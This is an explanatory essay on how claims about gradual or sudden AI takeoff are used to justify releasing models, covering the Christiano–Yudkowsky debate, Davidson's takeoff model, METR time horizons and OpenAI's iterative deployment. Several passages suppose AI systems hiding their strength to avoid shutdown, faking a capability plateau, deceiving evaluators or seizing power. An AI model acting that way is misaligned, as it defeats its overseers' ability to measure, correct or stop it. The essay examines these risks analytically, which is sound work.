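# How claims about gradual or sudden AI progress are used to justify release decisions

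## What takeoff shape means and why it bears on releasing AI models

When an AI company finishes training a model, it has to decide whether to release it to the public, hold it back, or use it only inside the company. Companies and governments often defend these decisions by forecasting that AI progress will be gradual or that it will be sudden. People who expect gradual progress see releasing today's model as useful practice, because the public finds its faults while they can still do only limited harm, and the company repairs them before releasing a slightly stronger model. Companies call this approach iterative deployment. The same release looks reckless to people who expect a sudden jump, because the faults of today's model may reveal little about the model that comes after the jump, and a series of harmless releases gives everyone false confidence that later models will be harmless too.

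Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff shape is how progress happens during that period, whether smoothly or in jumps, fast or slowly, and at a steady or an accelerating rate. Timelines are about how long it will be until highly capable AI exists. Short or long timelines can be combined with a fast or slow takeoff. For example, a person can expect to wait thirty years for such AI and then expect it to go far beyond human ability in a week.

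People confuse timelines with takeoff shape, partly because the same news tends to change estimates of both. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating once AI does all of the research.

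### Four claims inside the word "gradual"

Even with timelines set aside, "AI progress will be gradual" can mean four different things.

"Gradual" AI progress can mean continuous progress, in which capability does not jump relative to its inputs of computing power, data and research effort. Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes something close to this. "Gradual" can also mean slow in calendar time, with years or decades between human-level AI and anything far stronger. Continuous progress can still be fast, because the inputs themselves can surge, for instance when developers start using a stock of idle computing power (a compute overhang). The word can also mean that many developers are at similar levels, with none far ahead, or that hospitals, employers and governments will adopt AI slowly, whatever the laboratories achieve.

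People often make these claims together, though each could be true without the others. The cases below are invented and some are far-fetched, but they only have to be coherent to show this.

| Claim | A case in which it holds and the other three fail |
|---|---|
| No jumps relative to inputs | AI takes over the research at one company, and research effort there doubles every few weeks. Capability rises in step with the effort. Rivals fall hopelessly behind, and the products are everywhere within a year. |
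| Slow in calendar time | One laboratory makes three unexpected breakthroughs, fifteen years apart. Nobody manages to copy them, and the public takes up each one within weeks. |
| Many developers at similar levels | A published insight lets a dozen companies leap ahead in the same month, and their customers adopt the results at once. |
| Slow spread through society | One company's model leaps far past human ability overnight, while regulators are still deciding whether to allow its predecessors into hospitals. |

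These differences matter for release decisions. If progress has no jumps, a developer has some reason to expect lessons from one model to apply to the next, but may not have time to learn them. If progress is slow, engineers have time to fix faults and lawmakers have time to write rules, but they may be preparing for the wrong thing if a jump is coming. Rough parity among developers weakens the case for holding a model back, since a rival will soon offer something similar, and no company can stop the process alone. Slow adoption limits both the damage a bad release does in its first months and what the company learns from it.

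Gradual progress makes releasing this model good practice for the next only if progress is continuous and there is enough time between models to learn from the release. Each condition needs its own evidence.

### Christiano's slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's sudden one

Much of the vocabulary comes from a long dispute between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the dangers of advanced AI. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many groups. This contrast combines two of the four claims, continuity and the number of developers.

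In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines takeoff as slow if the world economy completes a doubling within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. "Slow" takeoff therefore includes several years of growth far above any previous rate, followed by even faster growth. Christiano expected the whole process to take only a few years.

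The main argument for the slow view is that anyone who can build a very powerful system could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that one would already be very valuable. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, lists the kind of history Christiano relies on: ships, computers and chess engines all improved along fairly orderly curves, and British economic output shows no visible break at the Industrial Revolution.

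Yudkowsky agrees that someone will be able to draw a smooth curve of AI progress afterwards, but does not think it will help anyone at the time. Alexander illustrated this with an AI whose intelligence, on some hidden scale, triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the same rate of growth changes society completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

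Yudkowsky also gives reasons why a smooth rise in ability might not show up in the economy. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, but a system able to seize power would not wait for their approval. A system would also have reason to hide its strength if it expected its operators to switch it off on finding out. In either case, economic figures would stay ordinary until very late. Christiano's test measures economic output, so if AI systems took control before the economy sped up, the test would not count the takeoff as slow, however smoothly the underlying ability had grown. Grace (2018) similarly conceded in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, though Grace thought this less likely than a takeover with one.

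This dispute rests on a disagreement about whether ability itself will rise smoothly. Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. The number of neurons grew about fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. AI companies, he argues, constantly look for useful abilities and would take such an easy gain as soon as it appeared. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows how a modest change in design can open up a huge range of skills at once. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee analogy deserves little weight. That seems right, but rejecting one argument for a jump doesn't show that there will be none. Christiano himself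 put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Slow and sudden takeoffs call for different preparations. In a slow takeoff, there are warnings, developers can experiment on systems a little below human level, and governments have time to react. But many companies and states shape the outcome, and none of them controls it. In a sudden takeoff, the safety work has to be finished in advance, without trial and error on the systems that matter, and a single developer may determine the outcome. A release policy designed for one kind of takeoff could be a poor fit for the other.

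### Why "slow" means larger effects earlier

A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense implies, if anything, more to worry about in the near term, although the word suggests less. This is easiest to see when the date of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is held fixed.

Suppose powerful AI arrives ten years from now. In a sudden takeoff, the economy might grow at 3% a year until then, so that after nine years output would be about 1.3 times today's. In a slow takeoff, output might follow the same path for five years and then double in the next four, reaching about 2.3 times today's. The slow takeoff would therefore cause upheaval while the world would still look normal under a sudden one. Christiano said the disagreement is about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. On the slow view, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then.

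Yudkowsky objected that the comparison is misleading because the arrival date of superintelligence isn't fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff often expect superintelligence later as well, so the large effects they predict may come later, measured from today, than those he predicts. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to treat timelines and takeoff shape separately. But slow takeoff still isn't the comfortable option, because a company that expects it should expect the models it releases *before* superintelligence to matter enormously, for good and ill.

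### Continuous progress that takes three years

In 2023, Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a detailed model of how fast AI could progress without a sudden jump. The model ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted upward for more efficient algorithms. It estimates the time between AI that can do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of it. The estimate covers only what AI is able to do, and employers may take longer to put the systems to work.

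Davidson guessed that between one and nine factors of ten in effective compute separate those two levels, most likely around four. Two feedback loops then move AI from the lower level to the higher one. Impressive systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and capable systems do part of the research themselves, which speeds up development of the next system.

The research loop becomes powerful because training an AI takes far more computation than running it. In Davidson's example, a company trains a human-level system with 10^32 operations over four months, so its computers perform about 10^25 operations a second. If it devotes a tenth of them to research, and each copy of the system needs 10^16 operations a second, it can run 100 million copies. By comparison, 20,000 human researchers who double the efficiency of AI software every two years spend 40,000 researcher-years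 on each doubling. If later doublings are a hundred times harder, each needs 4 million researcher-years, which the 100 million copies would supply in a month or less.

The obvious weak point is that research requires more than thinking. Experiments occupy computers for weeks, factories have to make the chips, and adding more researchers to a problem eventually stops helping. The model includes parameters for these bottlenecks, and at some settings no explosion occurs. Davidson chose values in line with what economists have found in comparable industries, but nobody has observed an economy with 100 million automated researchers.

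With Davidson's preferred settings, AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of work to doing all of it, and another one to twelve months to become very significantly superhuman. The central estimate for when AI could do all human work was around 2043, so in 2023 this was a forecast of fairly long timelines and a short takeoff. A company that released a model every six months would get about six releases between the 20% mark and full automation, and perhaps one or two more before superintelligence. Every curve in the forecast is continuous, but that doesn't show whether six releases would give enough practice, which depends on how long each lesson takes to learn.

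A single accelerating curve fits world output over the past 10,000 years, but on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution looks sudden. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* calls this kind of growth "continuous, but fast".

### Recursive self-improvement and the time horizon

The research loop in Davidson's model is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Yudkowsky regards this as the strongest reason to expect a sudden takeoff. He argues that the steady trends of the past reflect human researchers working at human speed, and that there is no reason for them to continue once much faster or cleverer minds do the work. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so the acceleration will build up visibly. Both can be right about the mechanism and still disagree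 about how many months the mediocre stage will last.

By late 2026 the mediocre stage had plainly begun. METR's assessment of Anthropic, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised it, found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with AI's own contribution to the research probably responsible for most of the change. Davidson split the loop into three links to see what this implied:

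1. More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson found this link much stronger than expected.
2. More labour has to become more total research effort, even if computing power for experiments does not grow. The doubling of speed rules out the strictest views of this bottleneck, but it could still bite later.
3. More effort has to yield more capable AI. Here Davidson revised only a little.

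If the three links together are strong enough, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If they are too weak, progress speeds up once and then settles at the higher rate. Davidson thought either outcome was still possible, and added that even a one-time speedup from automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, which is already more than society can handle.

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which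 the curve crosses 50%. The model itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes clear that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do anything a person could do in two hours. The tasks come with clear instructions and a checkable result, which most jobs lack.

The horizon has grown exponentially, and its doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and noted that much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a similar figure of about 131 days for the period since 2023. A model released six months after its predecessor would have a horizon 1.8 times as long at the historical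 rate and about 2.5 times as long at the 2025 rate. A company that kept to the same release schedule would therefore be taking bigger steps without having decided to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

How far to trust the number depends on what it is used for. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) raised a more serious objection using figures from inside OpenAI and Google.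 At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would suggest.

That is a good reason not to read the time horizon as a forecast of when AI will replace staff. It is less reassuring about misuse, because breaking into a computer system is closer to METR's tidy, checkable tasks than office work is. The trend also plots the time horizon against calendar date rather than inputs, so even a perfectly smooth line would not by itself show that progress is continuous in the sense that matters for applying lessons from one model to the next.

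### Continuity does not imply safety

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), alignment researcher Jan Kulveit compared two cliffs that look the same from a distance. One is a true step, with nothing between the bottom and the top, while the other is a very steep slope with places in between. Continuous AI progress would likewise pass through intermediate systems, such as ones that are fairly general but still poor at planning a takeover, or that tend to deceive but are bad at it.

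Systems like that would give developers more than one try. Kulveit imagined a developer who keeps testing a model during training on tasks designed to bring out deception. If progress is continuous, the model will not go from hopeless at deception to unbeatable in one training step. The developer would see the score begin to climb and could slow down or stop. Developers could also study models that deceive clumsily, and show them to people who doubted that the problem was real. If the ability instead appeared in a sudden jump, developers would get neither the warning nor the examples until it was too late.

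Kulveit nonetheless wrote that "continuity does not imply safety". Even if developers aligned each system almost perfectly, people might still end up powerless in a world run by AI systems they no longer understood.

One reader of the post described an algorithm that goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours of training, and questioned what use continuous progress would be in that case. Kulveit answered that a developer with sensible monitoring could still halt the run partway. Another reader pointed out that a deceptive system might fake a plateau at about human level until it was strong enough not to need to. Both exchanges suggest that continuous progress helps only a developer who measures the right thing, measures it often enough to catch changes, and is willing to stop when the result is bad. Competition especially weakens the willingness to stop.

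Even when AI progress is gradual, a small increase in ability can make some harmful act possible for the first time. A new model may be able to do it when the previous one could not, even though the two score almost the same on every test. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs to know how much ability the act requires, and it cannot learn this from a record of safely releasing models below that level.

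## How to tell whether a strategy depends on a belief or only cites it

A company can announce a release and predict gradual progress in the same document even if the prediction had no effect on the decision. Finding out whether it did requires asking what the company would have done if it had expected sudden progress.

A strategy depends on a belief if a plausible change in the belief would change the choice, while the options, the goals and all other beliefs stay the same. The change has to be plausible, which in practice means within the range of estimates that informed people defend, because almost any plan would change if its makers became certain of something absurd. Dependence also has to be judged separately for each choice and the options available. For example, the decision to release a model might not depend on whether AI progress is gradual or sudden, even if the decision about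 how long to test it first does.

Military planners arrived at nearly the same idea after the Cold War, when the US Army could no longer plan for one likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe *Assumption-Based Planning*, a method developed at the research institute RAND. They call an assumption important if negating it would significantly change an organisation's plans, and they ask separately whether plausible events could break it within the period the plan covers. As the term is used here, a plan depends on an assumption when the assumption meets both conditions.

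### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company can release a model now or hold it back, and the value of each choice depends on whether progress turns out to be gradual or sudden.

| | Progress is gradual | Progress jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −50 |
| Hold back | +4 | −10 |

Let *p* be the chance of a jump. Releasing has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 10 − 60*p*. Holding back has an expected value of 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*. Releasing is better when *p* is below 6/46, or about 13%.

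Holding the model back is worth 6 less than releasing it if progress is gradual and 40 more if progress jumps, so a fairly small chance of a jump is enough to justify holding back. At a 5% chance, release is worth 7 and holding back 3.3. At 30%, release is worth −8 and holding back −0.2. If informed estimates run from 5% to 30%, the choice depends on the belief. If they ran from 20% to 60%, the company should hold the model back whichever estimate was right.

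Doctors reason in the same way about treatment. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. When no further test is available, the threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. With a harm of 6 and a benefit of 40, the threshold is the same 13%.

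Real thresholds can be lower still. A patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung may be allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter on probability in medicine, many doctors would then start anti-clotting treatment at only a 5 to 10% probability of a clot. In another of the chapter's cases, a man with typical heart pain on exertion has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease, and a normal exercise test lowers this to 76%. Most doctors would treat him at a much lower probability than that, so the result cannot change the treatment. In the same way, a well-supported forecast about AI can be irrelevant to a release decision.

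Now suppose that releasing the model also earns the company money worth 60, however AI progresses. Releasing is then worth 70 if progress is gradual and 10 if it jumps, while holding back is worth 4 and −10. Releasing is better in both cases, so the company's belief about whether progress will be gradual or sudden has no effect on the choice.

A much smaller gain can have the same effect. Each point of commercial gain raises the threshold by 1/46, or about 2.2 percentage points. A gain of 10 therefore raises it from 13% to about 35%, which is above every estimate in the 5% to 30% range. At a gain of 40, the threshold reaches 100%.

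A company's decision can also depend on its beliefs about competitors rather than on the forecast. If a rival is about to release a similar model anyway, holding back might save only 5 in the event of a jump, instead of 40. The threshold then rises to 6/11, about 55%.

The company receives the commercial gain from a release, while much of the harm from a sudden jump in AI capabilities would fall on other people. The chance of a jump would therefore be decisive for a regulator who ignored the company's revenue, but not for the company, which counts it. As a result, a published argument for release can depend on progress being gradual even when the company's own decision does not.

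A plan's success can also depend on a belief when the choice of plan does not. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the RAND method, Dewar calls the assumptions that a plan's success depends on most "load-bearing". With the commercial gain included, release is worth 70 if AI progresses gradually and 10 if it jumps, so gradual progress is load-bearing for the plan's success. The company could honestly say that it was counting on gradual progress, even though it would still release the model if it expected a jump.

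### Justifying and motivating reasons

Philosophers distinguish the reasons that favour an act from the reasons that moved someone to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax still reduces obesity as much as it would under an honest Chancellor.

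A person can also act sincerely on a reason that doesn't justify the action. Othello kills Desdemona because he mistakenly believes she has been unfaithful. Likewise, a company might release a model because it sincerely but mistakenly believes that progress will be gradual.

People who want to know whether a release was a good idea have to examine the company's argument about gradual progress. Evidence that the company wanted the revenue, or that its executives believe the argument, doesn't show whether the argument is correct.

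Motives still help predict what a company will do next. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone runs into a burning house to rescue a child for the praise and reward. The child is just as safe, but the rescuer deserves less credit and is likely to stay outside next time if there is no reward. A company that releases models for revenue and cites gradual progress will probably keep releasing them if the evidence for gradual progress weakens.

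### Beliefs adopted after the decision

Companies often publish their reasons for a policy after adopting it. Psychologists call it rationalization when people act first and then construct the beliefs or desires that would have made the act sensible. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, reviews experiments in which people come to believe what they have constructed. In one, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Thinking they had chosen a destination made participants like it more. In a study at a racetrack, people thought a horse more likely to win once they had bet on it. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes the strength of this evidence. The experiments are also about individuals, whereas a company's strategy paper has many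 authors, some of whom may have held the belief long before the company acted on it.

A belief that someone adopts only after acting can still be true. Cushman's example is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood during pregnancy and nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but most mothers avoid them because it is the custom. A mother who looks at her own behaviour and concludes that the fish must be dangerous has invented a reason, since no such belief guided her. But the belief is correct, so it justifies what she was already doing, and she can infer from it that she shouldn't feed the fish to a sick person either.

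An AI company could be in her position. Software firms have long released products early and fixed them later. An AI company might pick up this habit, notice only afterwards that early release teaches it something about safety, and be right. Whether gradual progress makes release safer doesn't depend on when the company came to believe it.

Cushman expects rationalization to produce useful beliefs because evolution, culture or experience has shaped the behaviour that people are explaining. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions*, a 2020 reply to Cushman, objects that this goes too far because the usefulness of rationalization depends on the domain. Releasing advanced AI seems a poor domain for it. The market rewarded software firms for releasing early at a time when they could repair most bad releases within days. No firm has been through a sudden jump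 to superintelligence, so the industry's experience could not have taught it when to stop.

A belief can also become the basis of a policy that began for other reasons. Some theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* allow a similar change in a person's reasons for holding a belief. On these theories, a reason acquired later can count as a basis for the belief because it now sustains it. A company might likewise start releasing models for the revenue, but later come to rely on the belief that progress is gradual, so that it would stop releasing them if it lost that belief. Its strategy would then depend on the belief.

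### Five tests for documents

Five questions help to show whether a published strategy depends on a claim about takeoff shape:

1. Would the opposite claim lead to a different choice?
2. Do the authors state what would change the plan?
3. Does the belief impose any cost on the company?
4. Did the plan change when the belief did?
5. Is the claim precise enough to be wrong?

The most direct test of whether a strategy depends on a forecast is to reverse the forecast and see whether the strategy changes. Suppose a company argues that it should release its model because progress will be gradual and early release will teach it something. The reader can ask what the company would do if it expected a sudden jump instead. OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety describes the extra caution that would make sense in that case. Another company might reply that a jump would make it urgent to stay in the lead,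 and that it needs revenue from releases to do so. It would then release the model under either forecast, so its decision would not depend on the forecast.

This test has weaknesses. When a company hasn't discussed the opposite case, the reader has to construct it, and an ingenious reader can get either result. "Gradual" also has several opposites, so a company might change its plans if it expected a jump relative to inputs, but not if it expected fast but smooth progress. And a choice that is best on every forecast may be excellent, since the test only counts against the claim that the forecast supports it.

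If a plan depends on a belief, the planners should be able to describe what would make them abandon it. Dewar uses the word "signpost" for an event or threshold that shows an assumption has failed or is close to failing. In Dewar's example, a couple plans dinner on a restaurant patio, assuming good weather. A forecast of rain that morning is a signpost, and the couple should book a table indoors or choose another day. Similarly, an AI company could state in advance how large a gap between two successive models' scores on a particular test would make it suspend further releases.

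The absence of signposts doesn't prove much. Dewar and colleagues found that organisations rarely set out all the important assumptions behind their plans, even for their own use. Dewar adds that a successful organisation may forget the assumptions that once made its plan work, because they have become part of its routine. A published signpost can also mislead if the company sets it too far away to be reached, or rewrites it once it has been reached.

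It is more informative when a company spends money to prepare for being wrong. Dewar calls this a hedging action. For example, someone who expects an unreliable car to reach the restaurant can still arrange to borrow a neighbour's. Similarly, an AI company that expects gradual progress can still pay for the staff and systems it would need to withdraw a model within hours, in case progress is sudden.

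The cost of a decision is useful evidence about a company's motives more generally. If a belief only supports what the company would have done for money, an outsider can't tell whether the company acts on it. In the example with a commercial gain of 60, holding the model back would cost the company 66 if progress were gradual and 20 if it jumped. A company that held back anyway would have to be considering something besides its commercial interest, such as the harm to other people.

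Apparent sacrifices can have other explanations. A company may hold back a model because it lacks the computers to serve it to customers, or because it expects a reputation for caution to win contracts. A profitable decision isn't necessarily insincere, because the safest option is sometimes also the most profitable.

Changes over time give better evidence than a single document. If a company has said for years that it releases models because progress is gradual, and then comes to expect a jump, its release policy ought to change. Company decisions from 2026 are useful here because several developers had come to expect faster progress. But competitors, laws and the models themselves change at the same time, and a new policy may be a response to any of them. A company can also change its policy first and its stated forecast afterwards.

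A policy can depend on a belief and still stay the same when the belief changes. In the original example, a company should release if it puts the chance of a jump below 13%. A company that raised its estimate from 2% to 10% should therefore still release, while one that went from 10% to 16% should change course. Whether a revision crosses the threshold matters more than its size, but companies almost never publish enough to show where their threshold is.

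The most basic problem is that many claims about takeoff are too vague for anyone to notice when they fail. Events could contradict a forecast of slow takeoff that uses Christiano's economic definition, but "progress will be gradual" is compatible with almost anything, since at least one of the four meanings of "gradual" will usually fit. A company that relies on a claim like this never has to admit that its forecast was wrong, and so never has to reconsider the release policy based on it.

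Even a precise test can be a poor basis for a release policy. Christiano's test measures economic output, so a policy tied to it might react too late. A company may also honestly be unable to say exactly what a jump would look like and still decide well. In the worked example, it only has to judge whether the chance of a jump is above or below 13%.

### When several reasons are each sufficient

All five tests become unreliable when a company has more than one sufficient reason for the same choice. The encyclopedia's entry on belief compares this to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle. Either the four corner legs or the middle leg alone could hold the table up, so it falls only if both supports are removed.

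Suppose a company puts the chance of a jump at 5% and also stands to gain 60 from release. Release would be the better choice even without the money, because 5% is below the 13% threshold, and the money would make it the better choice even if a jump were much more likely. By the definition above, the choice doesn't depend on the forecast. The managers may still sincerely believe the forecast and may have had it in mind when they decided, so showing that a strategy doesn't depend on a belief doesn't show that the company is insincere about it.

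Philosophers disagree about such cases even when they can stipulate exactly what a person is thinking. The same encyclopedia entry describes a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a card reading. He then finds a sound but complicated argument for the same conclusion, which would not have convinced him without the reading. Keith Lehrer, who devised the example, thought the lawyer's belief was justified, but Alvin Goldman disagreed because the lawyer formed it solely on the basis of the cards. The same difficulty arises when a company has a good safety argument that would not have persuaded it alone, and outsiders also don't know what its managers were thinking.

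Lawsuits sometimes make private reasons public. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis of the rival laboratory DeepMind wrote to Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI, which OpenAI was promoting, might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record of Musk's case against Sam Altman, another co-founder. Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder, wrote to his colleagues that openness could be dangerous in a "hard takeoff", meaning sudden AI progress. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, OpenAI's published work could help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI should therefore become less open, he concluded, as it got closer to building AI. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy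 in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

When OpenAI (2024) publicly responded to Musk's lawsuit, it quoted part of this email in the main text of its statement but left out the warning about a hard takeoff and the remark about recruitment. Someone who read only that passage would learn that Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open, but would not learn why, or that recruitment was a reason for openness in the meantime.

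The concern about a sudden takeoff could well have been sincere, but it supported a policy that was likely to suit OpenAI anyway, because becoming less open later would also protect its research from competitors. The phrase "as we get closer" didn't specify when the policy had to change. The email is one founder's reply to a rival's criticism, and the other founders may have had different reasons. It establishes that recruitment was one reason for openness in 2016, but it can't show whether OpenAI would have shared its research without that reason.

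## The argument that gradual progress makes early release safer

In 2016 Sutskever argued that OpenAI should become less open because a sudden takeoff might occur. By 2025 the company was citing the gradual progress it expected as a reason to release its models. OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, as arriving in a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

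OpenAI justified iterative deployment by arguing that, if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In such a world, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also hoped that iterative deployment would give society time to adapt. If progress is discontinuous, OpenAI argued, a developer can only practise for the moment when AGI arrives, by treating today's systems more cautiously than they seem to warrant.

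### A promise without a trigger

OpenAI had argued for iterative deployment two years earlier, with less emphasis on the contrast between two worlds. In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, it published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI wanted to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience running them in the real world, so that there would be fewer situations in which people had only one chance to get AI right. It also argued that a gradual transition would let people see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and let governments regulate while the stakes were still fairly low.

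In this earlier version, a gradual transition was mostly something OpenAI hoped to bring about by releasing models. In the 2025 version, gradual progress is a fact about the technology that makes releasing them safe. The difference matters because release can only smooth the public's experience of AI. A company that kept five generations of models to itself and then released the last one would shock the public, and regular releases avoid that. But if a single training run produces a model far more capable than its predecessor, the jump is just as large whether or not the public had been using the predecessor.

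In 2023, OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination, but it thought that even a transition that began slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages.

OpenAI also wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift at some point, and that it would then "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment. The harms it listed were helping malicious people, causing social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. It named no event, test result or date that would show that the balance had shifted.

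Scott Alexander answered in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) with a comparison to an imagined case in which ExxonMobil publishes an excellent statement on climate change and promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist would wonder whether that would happen at a single, easily noticed point, and whether that point is still in the future. She might also suspect that an oil company would wait for a final proof that never comes.

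Alexander conceded that changing course late makes more sense for an AI company than for an oil company. Every half-degree of warming does some harm, whereas AI might do little harm until it reaches some level of ability. But the AI company then has to say how it will recognise that level. Alexander wanted OpenAI to publish firmer plans stating what would trigger its commitments, much as an oil company could bind itself to change on the day warming passes 1.5 degrees.

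OpenAI had once come closer to this in its charter, which promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Alexander called that a great start, then asked who would estimate the chance and who would decide what counts as AGI. He set a reminder to check a year later whether it had led to anything.

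OpenAI still named no trigger in 2025. It listed what it might do if a model's risks became unacceptable, such as limiting the model to trusted users or releasing tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. It said it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold, but did not describe what would show this.

### Five premises

"Progress is continuous, so release aids safety" leaves out most of the argument. A complete version needs five premises:

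1. Lessons from one model carry over to the next.
2. Dangerous failures appear first in weaker models, where people can recover from them.
3. Public release teaches things that internal or limited use cannot.
4. Developers and society act on the lessons in time.
5. Release does not speed up the race between developers enough to cancel the gain.

The claim that lessons carry over is about jumps, and the claim that people act in time is about speed. The argument's other premises could be false even if progress were smooth and slow. A failure might stay hidden in a weak model, a company might learn everything it needs from its own staff, and a release might set off a spending race among rivals who are all improving steadily. A jump would still make some of these premises less likely to hold, for instance by skipping the weaker model in which a failure would have shown up.

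### How far lessons carry over

It is reasonable to expect lessons to carry over between models that resemble each other. OpenAI has used what it learned from one language model to make later ones easier to steer, and cites the change from the first version of GPT-3 to ChatGPT as an early example. But in its 2025 document, it calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. This is a sensible view for engineers, but it is limited reassurance if one unexpected failure could be catastrophic.

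In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted that OpenAI cites a June 2022 experiment as an example of a safety method that improves as models become more capable. In the experiment, AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in AI-written summaries. A year later, however, OpenAI announced that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on human supervision and people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

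If OpenAI was right in 2023, a technique could work on a series of gradually improving models and then fail once they became too capable for their supervisors to oversee, even without a sudden jump in ability. Continuous progress makes it more likely that a lesson from one model will hold for the next, but it gives much less reason to think the lesson will hold ten models later.

Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supported iterative deployment for the models of the time but thought OpenAI was far too confident that AI progress is continuous. He listed five products since GPT-2 that felt to him like jumps: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research. He was most concerned about future jumps in which a safety method stops working just as the failures it used to prevent become more dangerous, since the same increase in ability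 could cause both. His list records his impressions and doesn't compare capability with inputs, so it can't show that progress was discontinuous in the strict sense. But a developer needs to know whether its precautions still work, and they can fail abruptly even when capability grows smoothly.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how much each model differs from the one before. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, as saying that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could keep to this, because some of its new systems might differ significantly from anything it had released before.

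### First critical tries

Yudkowsky has long argued that people must align AI (give it acceptable goals) on the "first critical try", because if they fail with a system powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to try again. Iterative deployment looks hopeless against such a failure, however much developers learn from smaller ones.

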